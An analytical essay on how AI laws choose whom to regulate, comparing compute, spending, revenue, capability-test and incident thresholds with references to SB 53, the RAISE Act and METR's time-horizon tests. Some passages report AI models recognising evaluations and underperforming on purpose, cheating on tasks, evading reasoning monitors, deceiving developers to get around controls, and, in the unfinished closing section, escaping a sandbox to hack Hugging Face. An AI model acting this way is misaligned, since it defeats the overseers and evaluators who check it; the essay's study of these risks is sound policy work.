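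Whether the drift is a fault depends on what the threshold is for. Adjusting for general inflation makes sense if the aim is to spare companies that can't afford compliance, because the wages of lawyers and auditors rise roughly with other prices. But if the aim is to find dangerous models, the threshold rises when it should fall. Suppose better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability over the same 2.1 years. A developer could then match the $139 million model for about $35 million, while the threshold stood at $106 million. The newest abilities may stay expensive, but the threshold would miss older ones that have become cheap and are still dangerous.

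### Why regulate the company

The main argument for counting money at the company level comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They object to using one property of a model to decide who is regulated, though not to proxies in general, since the law uses them all the time.

Some serious risks come from a developer's conduct rather than its models' properties, so testing the models wouldn't reveal them. A developer might guard a powerful algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might fail to vet new staff, one of whom sabotages the systems that keep its models safe. It might also quietly abolish the internal procedure meant to prevent both.

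Other risks come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks non-public data about making biological threats, and a much weaker model that has some of that data. Each might look acceptable alone, but a careless company could let them work together. They also doubt that hundreds of small models running in parallel must be less dangerous than one large model because each took less compute to train.

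They compare AI companies with banks and drug makers. Once a drug has shipped, nothing its maker does is likely to make those pills riskier, but a bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank's own procedures fail. American law therefore regulates drugs mostly product by product and banks largely as institutions. A widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, because people keep finding new ways to attack it, such as hiding instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read. The company has to keep watching for such attacks after release.

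Regulating the company also avoids having to define a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software, and a law that requires a report for each new model has to say which of these changes count. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying. Between these reports, it would also disclose any major decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially, whatever the company called it.

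These are good reasons for duties that cover a whole company, but they don't establish that spending is the best way to choose the companies. A law could select companies by the compute used to train their largest model and then regulate their security and hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this would capture many of the benefits, but they favor a spending trigger for more practical reasons. They argue that the companies at the frontier, and their budgets, change more slowly than the technology, so legislators would need to revise the threshold less often and could more easily tell when to do so. A high threshold would also spare startups and let a few expert officials concentrate on a small number of firms.

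Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, so duties can begin before the money is spent. Covered research means developing or training models on large and varied data so that they can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at a level comparable to or above typical human thinking. The $1 billion figure is illustrative. Legislators could also count only spending on compute, or set two spending tests and cover companies that meet either one or only those that meet both.

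### Two objections

A company might divide its research budget among several legal entities to keep each one below the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has long dealt with this tactic. Courts can disregard the separation between a company and its owners when someone abuses it, labour law can treat closely linked firms as one employer, and bank regulators look at who controls whom. The tactic would also be easy to spot in AI, because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

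They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to models that cost far less. They concede that rules for the largest companies might then be inadequate, and say they have no very good answer for the rest. Strict controls on owning or using powerful models would, they argue, threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They favour heavy investment in protecting infrastructure, and argue that the leading companies would still need separate rules because the newest risks would appear first at those companies.

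The *California Report*, which Bommasani and other experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request after he vetoed SB 1047, is more sceptical of company size. It calls generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable". A small company can build an influential and possibly risky model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by number of employees. A threshold based on the size of the whole business could also cover a huge firm in another industry that is only trying AI out.

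Three trade groups used this passage against SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), reproduces a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. The groups wanted the bill to focus on a model's risk, regardless of its developer's size, and complained that the $500 million revenue test excluded small developers of dangerous models.

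The passage weakens the case for a research-spending test less than the case for a revenue test. Bommasani and colleagues warn against customary measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, and spending on general-purpose AI research is specific to it. Such a test would exclude a supermarket chain's sales and would cover a laboratory with few employees and enormous computing bills. However, the DeepSeek example does apply to a research-spending test, and it raises the same objection that Ball and Ramakrishnan couldn't fully answer. A small company's total research spending would exceed the cost of one training run but could still be well under $1 billion.

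### Four hard cases

The table applies the three measures to four invented companies. The thresholds are $100 million for a training run, from SB 1047; $1 billion for yearly AI research spending, from Ball and Ramakrishnan; and $500 million for revenue, from SB 53. The table applies each threshold as if it were the law's only test.

| Company | Largest training run | AI research in a year | Revenue in a year |
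|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell | $400 million: covered | $3 billion: covered | None: not covered |
| Large retailer with a small model | $2 million: not covered | $150 million: not covered | $40 billion: covered |
| Developer of open-weight models | $120 million: covered | $600 million: not covered | $50 million: not covered |
| Company split into four equal affiliates | $200 million, run by one affiliate: covered | $600 million each: covered only if the law adds them up | $300 million each: covered only if the law adds them up |

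A revenue threshold works badly for the laboratory, which could be using a very powerful model internally, or failing to protect it from thieves, long before it has a customer. Revenue is also a late signal. SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company that launched its first product in January and sold $2 billion worth by December would not become a large developer until the following January. A threshold based on research spending would cover the laboratory early, particularly if it counted planned spending.

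The retailer example shows why a sensible law would not use revenue alone, and SB 53 does not. The outcome of a research-spending test depends on the definition of research. Work on demand forecasting or warehouse robots falls outside Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording, which requires a broadly capable model. Large technology companies are harder to judge because the same engineers and data centres may serve general-purpose AI, advertising and search.

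An open-weight developer publishes its model's parameters so anyone can run or modify it. Other companies can earn money by hosting the model, so the developer's revenue is a poor guide to how many people use it or how much harm it could do. In the table, only the training cost measure covers the developer, and only narrowly. If chip prices halved, the same training run would cost $60 million and none of the three measures would cover the company.

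A company can avoid a research-spending or revenue test by splitting into affiliates, unless the law adds the affiliates' figures together, as SB 53 does for revenue. A training-cost test would still apply, because it is based on the model rather than the company. To avoid that test, the company would also have to split the training, for example by having one affiliate sell a partly trained model to another. The law would then need a rule for adding the two affiliates' training costs together.

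### What French firms did at 50 employees

Economists have studied how firms behave near size thresholds in other areas of regulation. In France, many labour laws apply once a firm has 50 employees. It must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and share profits with staff, among other duties.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007, concentrating on about 200,000 in manufacturing. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but they found a bulge just below 50 employees, a gap just above, and fewer large firms than the smooth pattern predicts. From one year to the next, 12% of firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly that size, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those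 with 52.

To estimate the cost of the regulation from this pattern, they built a model in which better managers run larger firms and each manager picks the most profitable size. The regulatory cost that best explained the firm sizes in the data was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. They estimated the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP given that French wages are slow to fall, or 1.3% if wages could adjust freely.

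Firms splitting into subsidiaries couldn't explain all of the drop at 50, because the drop also appeared among stand-alone firms. But counting each business group's subsidiaries together made the drop less pronounced, which suggests that some groups did split to stay under the threshold.

Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, suggest instead that many firms grew past the threshold but declared 49 employees. The tax records contain the number of employees that each firm declares. When they recalculated the number from payroll records, which list every job and are much harder to falsify, the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms declaring too few employees also jumped from about 50% to 70% just where the true number reached 50.

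This worked because the duties followed the declared number in practice. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25% to 60% when declared size passed 49, but hardly changed when actual size reached 50. Firms that under-reported also kept growing about as fast as the others. Garicano and colleagues had doubted that cheating mattered much, partly because investment and working hours also shifted near the threshold. They also got similar cost estimates from payroll data. Their estimate rests on the shortage of larger firms as well as on the spike, so the evidence of under-reporting doesn't refute it outright. But that evidence makes 3.4% of GDP look too high, because the calculation assumes that firms above the threshold bear costs that many of them were avoiding.

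The French case shows the risk of basing AI regulation on numbers that companies report and nobody checks, such as research spending. A company just above $1 billion could reclassify some of its AI research as product engineering or general computing, much as a French firm with 52 employees could declare 49. Revenue is harder to understate because auditors, tax authorities and investors all examine it, but it is also the weakest indicator of danger. Askenazy and colleagues recommend that the French government enforce the law using reliable records it already has. For AI spending, the nearest equivalents would be records of chip purchases and cloud bills.

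The estimates of economic damage apply much less well to AI thresholds. Thousands of French firms have around 50 employees, and the cost of the rules grows with each worker they add. But very few companies are near an AI threshold, and the cost of a safety framework or a transparency report is mostly fixed. If these duties cost a company $5 million a year, and it keeps 25 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, turning away $20 million in sales would cost it just as much. A company with potential revenue of $510 million might therefore hold back to stay below $500 million, but one that could reach $550 million would do better to comply. Staying below the threshold would be worth more if the duties included waiting for government approval.

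### What happened when Congress raised the line for banks

American bank regulation uses thresholds in dollars of assets. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra rules on banks when their assets crossed $10 billion and $50 billion, according to Columbia Business School. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023) estimated the cost of those rules from the way banks bunched below the thresholds. In a 2021 draft, they put it at 0.52% of yearly profit for a $50 billion bank, or about $4 million, and noted that most surveys of banks had produced much higher figures. Legislators might allow for a similar gap when AI companies describe the burden of a proposed threshold.

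In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold for stricter bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank was below the new threshold when it failed in March 2023 (Fortune, 2023). The Federal Reserve's review, quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), found that the looser rules had lowered the bank's capital and liquidity requirements. Stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", but would probably have made it more resilient.

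The threshold was one of several causes. The first one listed in the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* is the failure of the bank's board and managers to handle its risks. Supervisors also underestimated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and were too slow to make it fix the ones they found. The looser approach after 2018 made matters worse by lowering standards and encouraging supervisors to be less assertive.

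The case supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's claim that a firm's practices can turn ordinary products into a danger. It also shows how much depends on where the threshold is, even when everyone agrees on the unit. But legislators can't use it to decide where to put an AI threshold. A bank's assets closely track what its depositors and creditors could lose if it fails, while an AI company's revenue or research budget has no such direct relation to the damage its models could do.

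The Durbin Amendment, which sets another of the Dodd-Frank thresholds, limits the fees that banks with at least $10 billion in assets can collect on debit card payments. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) reports that the $10 billion figure is not adjusted for inflation and now applies to about 130 institutions, up from about 80 at the start. An unadjusted revenue threshold for AI companies would likewise cover more firms each year as prices and sales rose. A fixed training-cost threshold, by contrast, would allow more compute each year before it applied, because computing gets cheaper.

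Financial technology companies also get around the Durbin line without creating affiliates, by offering cards through independent partner banks that are each below $10 billion, and so keep the higher fees. A large AI company could similarly pay an independent startup to train a model for it. Adding up affiliates wouldn't cover that startup, because the large company doesn't control it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would count the payment if it went towards covered research, but a revenue test would not. A training-cost test would cover the startup itself if the run was expensive enough, whoever paid for it.

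## The case for counting capabilities

A developer can hire an outside laboratory, shift spending between affiliates or find a cheaper way to train without making its model any worse at breaking into a computer network. Those who favour counting capabilities conclude that regulation should be based on that ability itself. Legislators care about 10^26 operations only because of what a model trained with that much compute might be able to do.

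The gain from counting capabilities instead of compute depends on how accurately tests measure capability. Compute predicts risk only through loss and capability. With an illustrative correlation of 0.8 at each of the three links (compute to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk), compute correlates with risk at about 0.51. A perfect measure of capability would correlate with risk at 0.8, and a test that correlates with capability at 0.8 would correlate with risk at 0.64. Compute correlates with capability at 0.64 in this example, so officials would do better to count compute if their tests' correlation with capability were below 0.64.

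### A definition that follows the models

Michelle Lopes Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the Center for Data Innovation in August 2026, argues that American law should define frontier AI by capability and that the 10^26 threshold never had a strong technical basis. No model on the market had reached the threshold when President Biden's order introduced it in 2023, and Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, far more than the handful the threshold's designers had in mind.

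Maldonado also points out that developers can get a capable model without a large training run. They can distil a bigger model, store its parameters with fewer bits, or remove the parameters that matter least. Newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, and training compute doesn't include that work. Two models with the same abilities can therefore fall under different rules. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that provision.

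Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on the capabilities that matter for the risks these laws address. The agency would consult companies and update the definition regularly. The EU's AI Act is a partial precedent because it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models and lets the European Commission amend the compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

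The proposal sets out a process but doesn't name a test. It also doesn't settle whether "frontier AI" means the models at the cutting edge or every model above a certain level of danger. Toner and Fist described this choice in 2023 after a series of workshops with academics, companies and civil society groups. They thought the cutting-edge definition was more workable, since they mainly wanted governments to be able to anticipate developments in AI.

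Maldonado wants the regulated category to stay small and to follow dangerous capabilities, but these aims may conflict. Suppose five models can help an amateur make a dangerous virus in 2027, and 200 can in 2030. A definition based on danger would cover all 200, which is the kind of growth Maldonado objects to in the compute threshold. A definition based on the cutting edge would release most of them from regulation even though they were as dangerous as before.

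### From a threat to a duty

To write a capability threshold, officials have to start with a particular threat, such as criminals with modest technical skills who break into hospital networks and demand a ransom. The example includes an attacker, a method and a victim, so evaluators know what to look for.

Officials then decide what level of ability would matter. If an attack has five steps and the criminals have a 60% chance of completing each one, the attack works about 8% of the time. A model that raises every step to 80% raises the attack's chance of success to 33%. But if the criminals have only a 5% chance at one step and the model can't help with it, the attack works only about 2% of the time, even if the model raises the other four steps to 80%. A model's effect depends heavily on the hardest step, so testing only the easy ones could cause needless alarm.

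Officials would then need a test. They might decide that the danger begins when a model succeeds half the time at intrusions that would take a skilled professional 20 hours. Evaluators would build practice networks, have the model try to break into them and record how often it succeeded.

The threshold also needs a margin for what the test misses. If evaluators test every six months and abilities double every 3.6 months, the newest models will improve a little more than threefold between tests. Officials might also assume that determined criminals will get twice as much out of a model as the evaluators did. Together these allowances make a factor of about 6.3, so the law would have to apply at about three hours instead of 20. It would then also impose duties on developers whose models can manage a four-hour intrusion but nothing longer. Capability thresholds, like compute thresholds, have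 to cover some harmless models if officials want to be sure of catching the dangerous ones.

The last part is the duty that applies above the threshold. The developer might have to protect the model's parameters from theft, block requests for help with attacks and watch for suspicious users. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an "if-then" relationship. If a measure of danger reaches one threshold, a measure of the safeguards must reach another. A developer that can't make its safeguards strong enough should stop developing or deploying the model until it can.

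### How precisely companies state their thresholds

AI companies already use this design in their safety frameworks, published under names such as "preparedness framework" and "responsible scaling policy". California requires large developers to have such a framework. In Europe, companies can meet their duties for systemic-risk models by signing a code of practice that also requires one. These frameworks are the best evidence of whether a capability threshold can be precise enough to put into law.

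Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Every company scored less than 25% on the part that matters most for a threshold, defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Several companies judged risk by comparison with their competitors, which would let standards slip across the whole industry. Most had almost no process for finding dangers outside familiar categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

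The study graded what companies wrote, and their practices may be better or worse. It also dates from December 2025, just before California's law took effect. But nine months later, in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) still found the industry's thresholds "largely qualitative". Their paper, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, gives the example of "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for the help a model gives someone trying to make a biological weapon. The phrase identifies the right worry, but nobody could enforce it consistently. If 10% of novices complete a laboratory procedure without the model and 15% complete it with the model, one company might call that meaningful and another might not.

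California's law gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A violation is easier to show if the company promised safeguards at "20 hours" than if it promised them at "meaningful uplift". Legislators who want numerical thresholds will probably need an agency to set them.

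Jackson and colleagues also object that even with a precise threshold, a capability test measures only whether an ability exists, not how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow. Both depend on who wants to attack, how well the targets defend themselves and what safeguards surround the model. The researchers would therefore base thresholds on estimated probabilities of harm. Capability is still a proxy for danger, though a closer one than compute or money.

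### Measuring ability in hours of human work

The hours in the hospital example come from a real unit, the time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR uses to compare models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

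METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the difficulty is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, METR counts it as a four-hour task. Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, which one can write as:

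Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. Suppose a model has a horizon of 10 hours and b is 1, a value chosen for simplicity. It would succeed on 80% of tasks that take people two and a half hours, and on 20% of those that take 40 hours.

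A law that used this unit would have to specify a success rate, because the same model has a horizon of 10 hours at 50% and two and a half hours at 80%. A company that wants to rely on a model would care about the higher rate. An attacker who can retry after a failure might accept the lower one, although retrying has limited benefit. METR found that on tasks close to its horizon, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying would have raised its success rate from about half to two thirds at most.

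In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) found the same long-run rate with a larger set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would pass a threshold of 100 hours in about seven months.

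The trend in time horizons is better established than any single measurement. In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts where people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than the typical expert, by as much as individuals differ from each other, all the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 27 hours might then really be 12 hours or 62. At the current pace, that would move a forecast date by about four months, which a forecaster could tolerate, but a company whose legal duties began at 25 hours could reasonably dispute the measurement in court.

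The difficulty of tasks for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time they take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30, and rose steadily with human time elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This matters little for a fixed threshold, which only has to separate models above it from models below. It matters more for a rule like the one in the SAFE AI draft, which would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Under such a rule, a limit of one doubling a year would be strict in one part of the range and lenient in another.

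### Tasks that are hard to score

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check whether the model succeeded. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Officials can't infer how much a model knows about viruses from a long horizon in software, so a law concerned with both would need at least two tests.

Its November update added more open-ended work. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Tasks like these are closer to running a research programme, but somebody has to judge each answer, and judges can disagree.

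Results on ordinary office work are even further from the headline figures. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's own capabilities index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark results with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their companies. Naam estimated from benchmark scores that the best models in September had a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes).

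Naam extrapolates from benchmark scores to hours, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. The gap is still too large to dismiss, and it would matter a great deal to an employer deciding whether to replace staff. It is less clear what the gap means for a safety law. Employees hand over whatever work comes up and leave much of the context unstated. An attacker can choose a well-defined task, prepare it carefully and discard the failures, which is closer to METR's conditions. But a well-defended network is at least as messy a setting as an office.

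### Waiting for the results

A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts, but can test its capabilities only once the model exists. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. By then, a thief might have copied the parameters, or the company might have started using the model internally.

Better testing shortens this delay but doesn't remove it. Evaluators can test unfinished versions during training, and with a wide margin, a developer whose current model is close to the threshold can prepare for the next one to cross it. A compute filter works better for duties that have to start on the first day, such as guarding against theft.

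### What a low score can prove

A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, but a model may fail because the evaluators gave it poor tools, too little computing power or unhelpful instructions. METR tries to avoid this by first running each model on a small set of practice tasks. It chooses a "scaffold", the software that gives a model tools and manages its work, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. After the main test, METR checks whether the model had enough computing power to finish and whether it cheated.

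Even careful evaluators can't anticipate everything users will discover later. Stelling and colleagues note that better scaffolding or new attack methods can make stronger safeguards necessary even when the model hasn't changed. A law can partly address this by requiring a safety margin and new tests after release.

High scores are therefore much better evidence than low ones, so a capability test is a good way to bring a model under regulation but a poor way to exempt one. The European Union allows a developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations to seek an exemption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Such a developer gains from a low score, so it has little reason to look hard for its model's best performance. Results from an outside evaluator with no stake in the outcome would be more convincing.

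The problem gets worse if models can detect when they are being tested. Such a model might deliberately do badly on a test, or behave well only when it detects one. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues listed this "evaluation awareness" among their concerns about using test results as evidence. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

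That second finding weakens one of the main defences. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The same review found many cases of cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. An evaluator who saw only the final scores couldn't have made either check.

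Outside evaluators can help detect a model that hides its abilities, provided they can see its reasoning and learn how the company trained it. A compute filter can't detect such a model, but it keeps the developer's basic duties in place whatever the model scores on tests. Neither measure would reliably expose a model that both recognised a test and concealed its reasoning. Better methods might, but it would be unwise to write a law today that depends on them.

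For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined non-public evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions. A regulator who received only the public version would have to take the conclusions on trust, so a law that relies on outside evaluators should also give officials access to the full report.

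### When models outgrow the test

Evaluators can't tell two models apart if both complete nearly every task. METR warned in May 2026 that its time-horizon readings above 16 hours were unreliable because its task set had too few long or difficult tasks that the newest models fail. Its new tasks extend the range, but each extension costs more than the last. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of paid skilled work, and more if some of the experts failed. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a set of tasks four times as long as today's models can manage would last about seven months.

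Saturation affects some kinds of threshold more than others. If a law's duties begin at 10 hours, officials only need to know that a model is above 10, so a test that can't measure beyond 16 is still adequate. Saturation is a bigger problem for the Center for Data Innovation's moving definition, because identifying the most capable models requires a test that the best ones haven't mastered, and officials need a new one each time the field catches up. It is also a problem for anyone who wants to certify that a model lacks some greater ability, since a perfect score on easy tasks leaves the model's upper limit unknown.

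Better tests are the only direct way to measure abilities that existing tests miss. A compute filter can reduce the number of models that need the expensive new tests, and outside evaluators can spread the cost of developing them.

### Who pays for the tests

Testing every new model would be too expensive for many startups, as Transformer's article warned. METR's evaluation involves about a thousand runs, human review of suspected cheating and frequent restarts when equipment fails. A ten-person startup with a model for summarising legal documents would struggle to do the same. Even METR can't keep up with the leading companies. When it updated its results in May 2026, it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

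*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* proposes a compute filter that solves most of this by exempting small training runs. But the filter would also exempt small distilled models, which may have inherited dangerous abilities from their teacher models. Such models led Maldonado to look for an alternative to compute.

Toner and Fist suggest two ways to combine the criteria. A law could set a very high compute threshold and also cover particular models below it based on other measures, such as benchmark scores. Or it could cover many models at first and let developers earn exemptions. Capability tests suit the first approach better because it relies on high scores, which are harder to fake than the low scores an exemption would require.

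Counting capabilities would also spare small developers most of the cost. Once a model is public, officials or an outside evaluator can test it, as METR does with the models on its list. They could start with a short, cheap test and reserve the full evaluation for models that did surprisingly well. The developer would pay nothing unless its model crossed the threshold. This wouldn't work for small models that companies keep private. By the time an open-weight model was tested, people could already have downloaded copies.

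## The case for counting harms and incidents

Supporters of counting harms would base duties on what AI systems have done, because the public wants the law to prevent injuries, thefts and damage. Evaluators find only the dangers they think to test for. People can also agree that a hospital's network went down without agreeing on which models are dangerous or why.

A rule based on harm also covers models that rules based on other units miss. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), DeepSeek's models were below California's compute threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2025. But in US government tests, they had been far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

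Counting harms and incidents also covers misuse of ordinary models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. The attacks changed neither the model's training compute nor its developer's revenue, so neither measure would have recorded them.

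Supporters differ on when the law should act. Under liability, a company pays after its system has done damage. Incident rules make companies report certain events, which can trigger further duties. Risk limits cap the harm a model is likely to cause, and apply before any harm occurs.

### Paying for harm afterwards

Liability needs no threshold, since a court can hear a case against a company of any size. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an attack in which the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

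In theory, a company that must pay for all the damage it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. This incentive weakens when the damage could exceed what the company can pay. Suppose a precaution costs $30 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point. It prevents $100 million of expected damage, so it is worth taking. But a company with only $2 billion to lose would reduce its own expected losses by just $20 million, so it would be better off skipping the precaution.

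In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when a small accident shows a company was risking a much larger one, the court should add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk, so that the company pays while it still can. This depends on small accidents coming before large ones, and on somebody suing over them.

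California moved away from liability. The vetoed SB 1047 would have held large companies liable for catastrophic harm from their models, whereas SB 53 relies on transparency, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* explains.

### What companies have to report

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are theft of a model's parameters or tampering with them, and loss of control over a model, if they lead to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

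New York's RAISE Act defines catastrophic risk exactly as California does, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). In an earlier version, a harm counted only if it was a probable consequence of the developer's activities and those activities were a substantial factor in it. New York dropped both conditions, which would have given companies many grounds to dispute whether a harm counted before reporting it.

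| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Deaths or injuries from stolen or altered parameters or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, with California's definition of catastrophic risk | 72 hours |
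| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Events that demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request | 72 hours |

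The European rules cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the deadlines come from the code that companies can sign to show compliance. They apply to much smaller events than California's catastrophe test does. A single death counts, and so does a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt.

The criminal behind the extortion campaign against 17 organisations demanded up to $500,000 from each victim, or at most $8.5 million in total. Even if all 17 attacks are treated as a single incident, that is less than 1% of California's property-damage threshold for a catastrophe.

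### The value of a life in SB 53

SB 53 counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures 50 people or causes $1 billion in property damage. If legislators thought these two harms equally serious, they were valuing each casualty at about $20 million. An earlier version, which the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed in July 2025, set the thresholds at 100 casualties or the same $1 billion, which implies $10 million per casualty.

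The US Department of Transportation publishes the dollar value it uses for preventing a death, because it has to decide whether safety rules are worth their cost. This value, called the value of a statistical life, was $13.7 million for 2024. It reflects how much people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death.

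At that value, 50 deaths come to $685 million, not far from California's $1 billion threshold. SB 53 counts 50 serious injuries the same as 50 deaths, but the department values a serious injury at 10.5% of a death, or about $1.4 million, so 50 of them come to $72 million.

Legislators probably never meant to put a dollar value on a death, but the way they wrote the definition affects which disasters qualify. A cyberattack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall short of both thresholds, although the combined harm would be $1.7 billion at the Act's implied ratio of $20 million per death. A law could add deaths and damage, but it would then have to state how many dollars a death is worth.

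### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure this accurately, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models ran in a sandbox, a closed environment whose only route to the internet was a service that fetched software packages.

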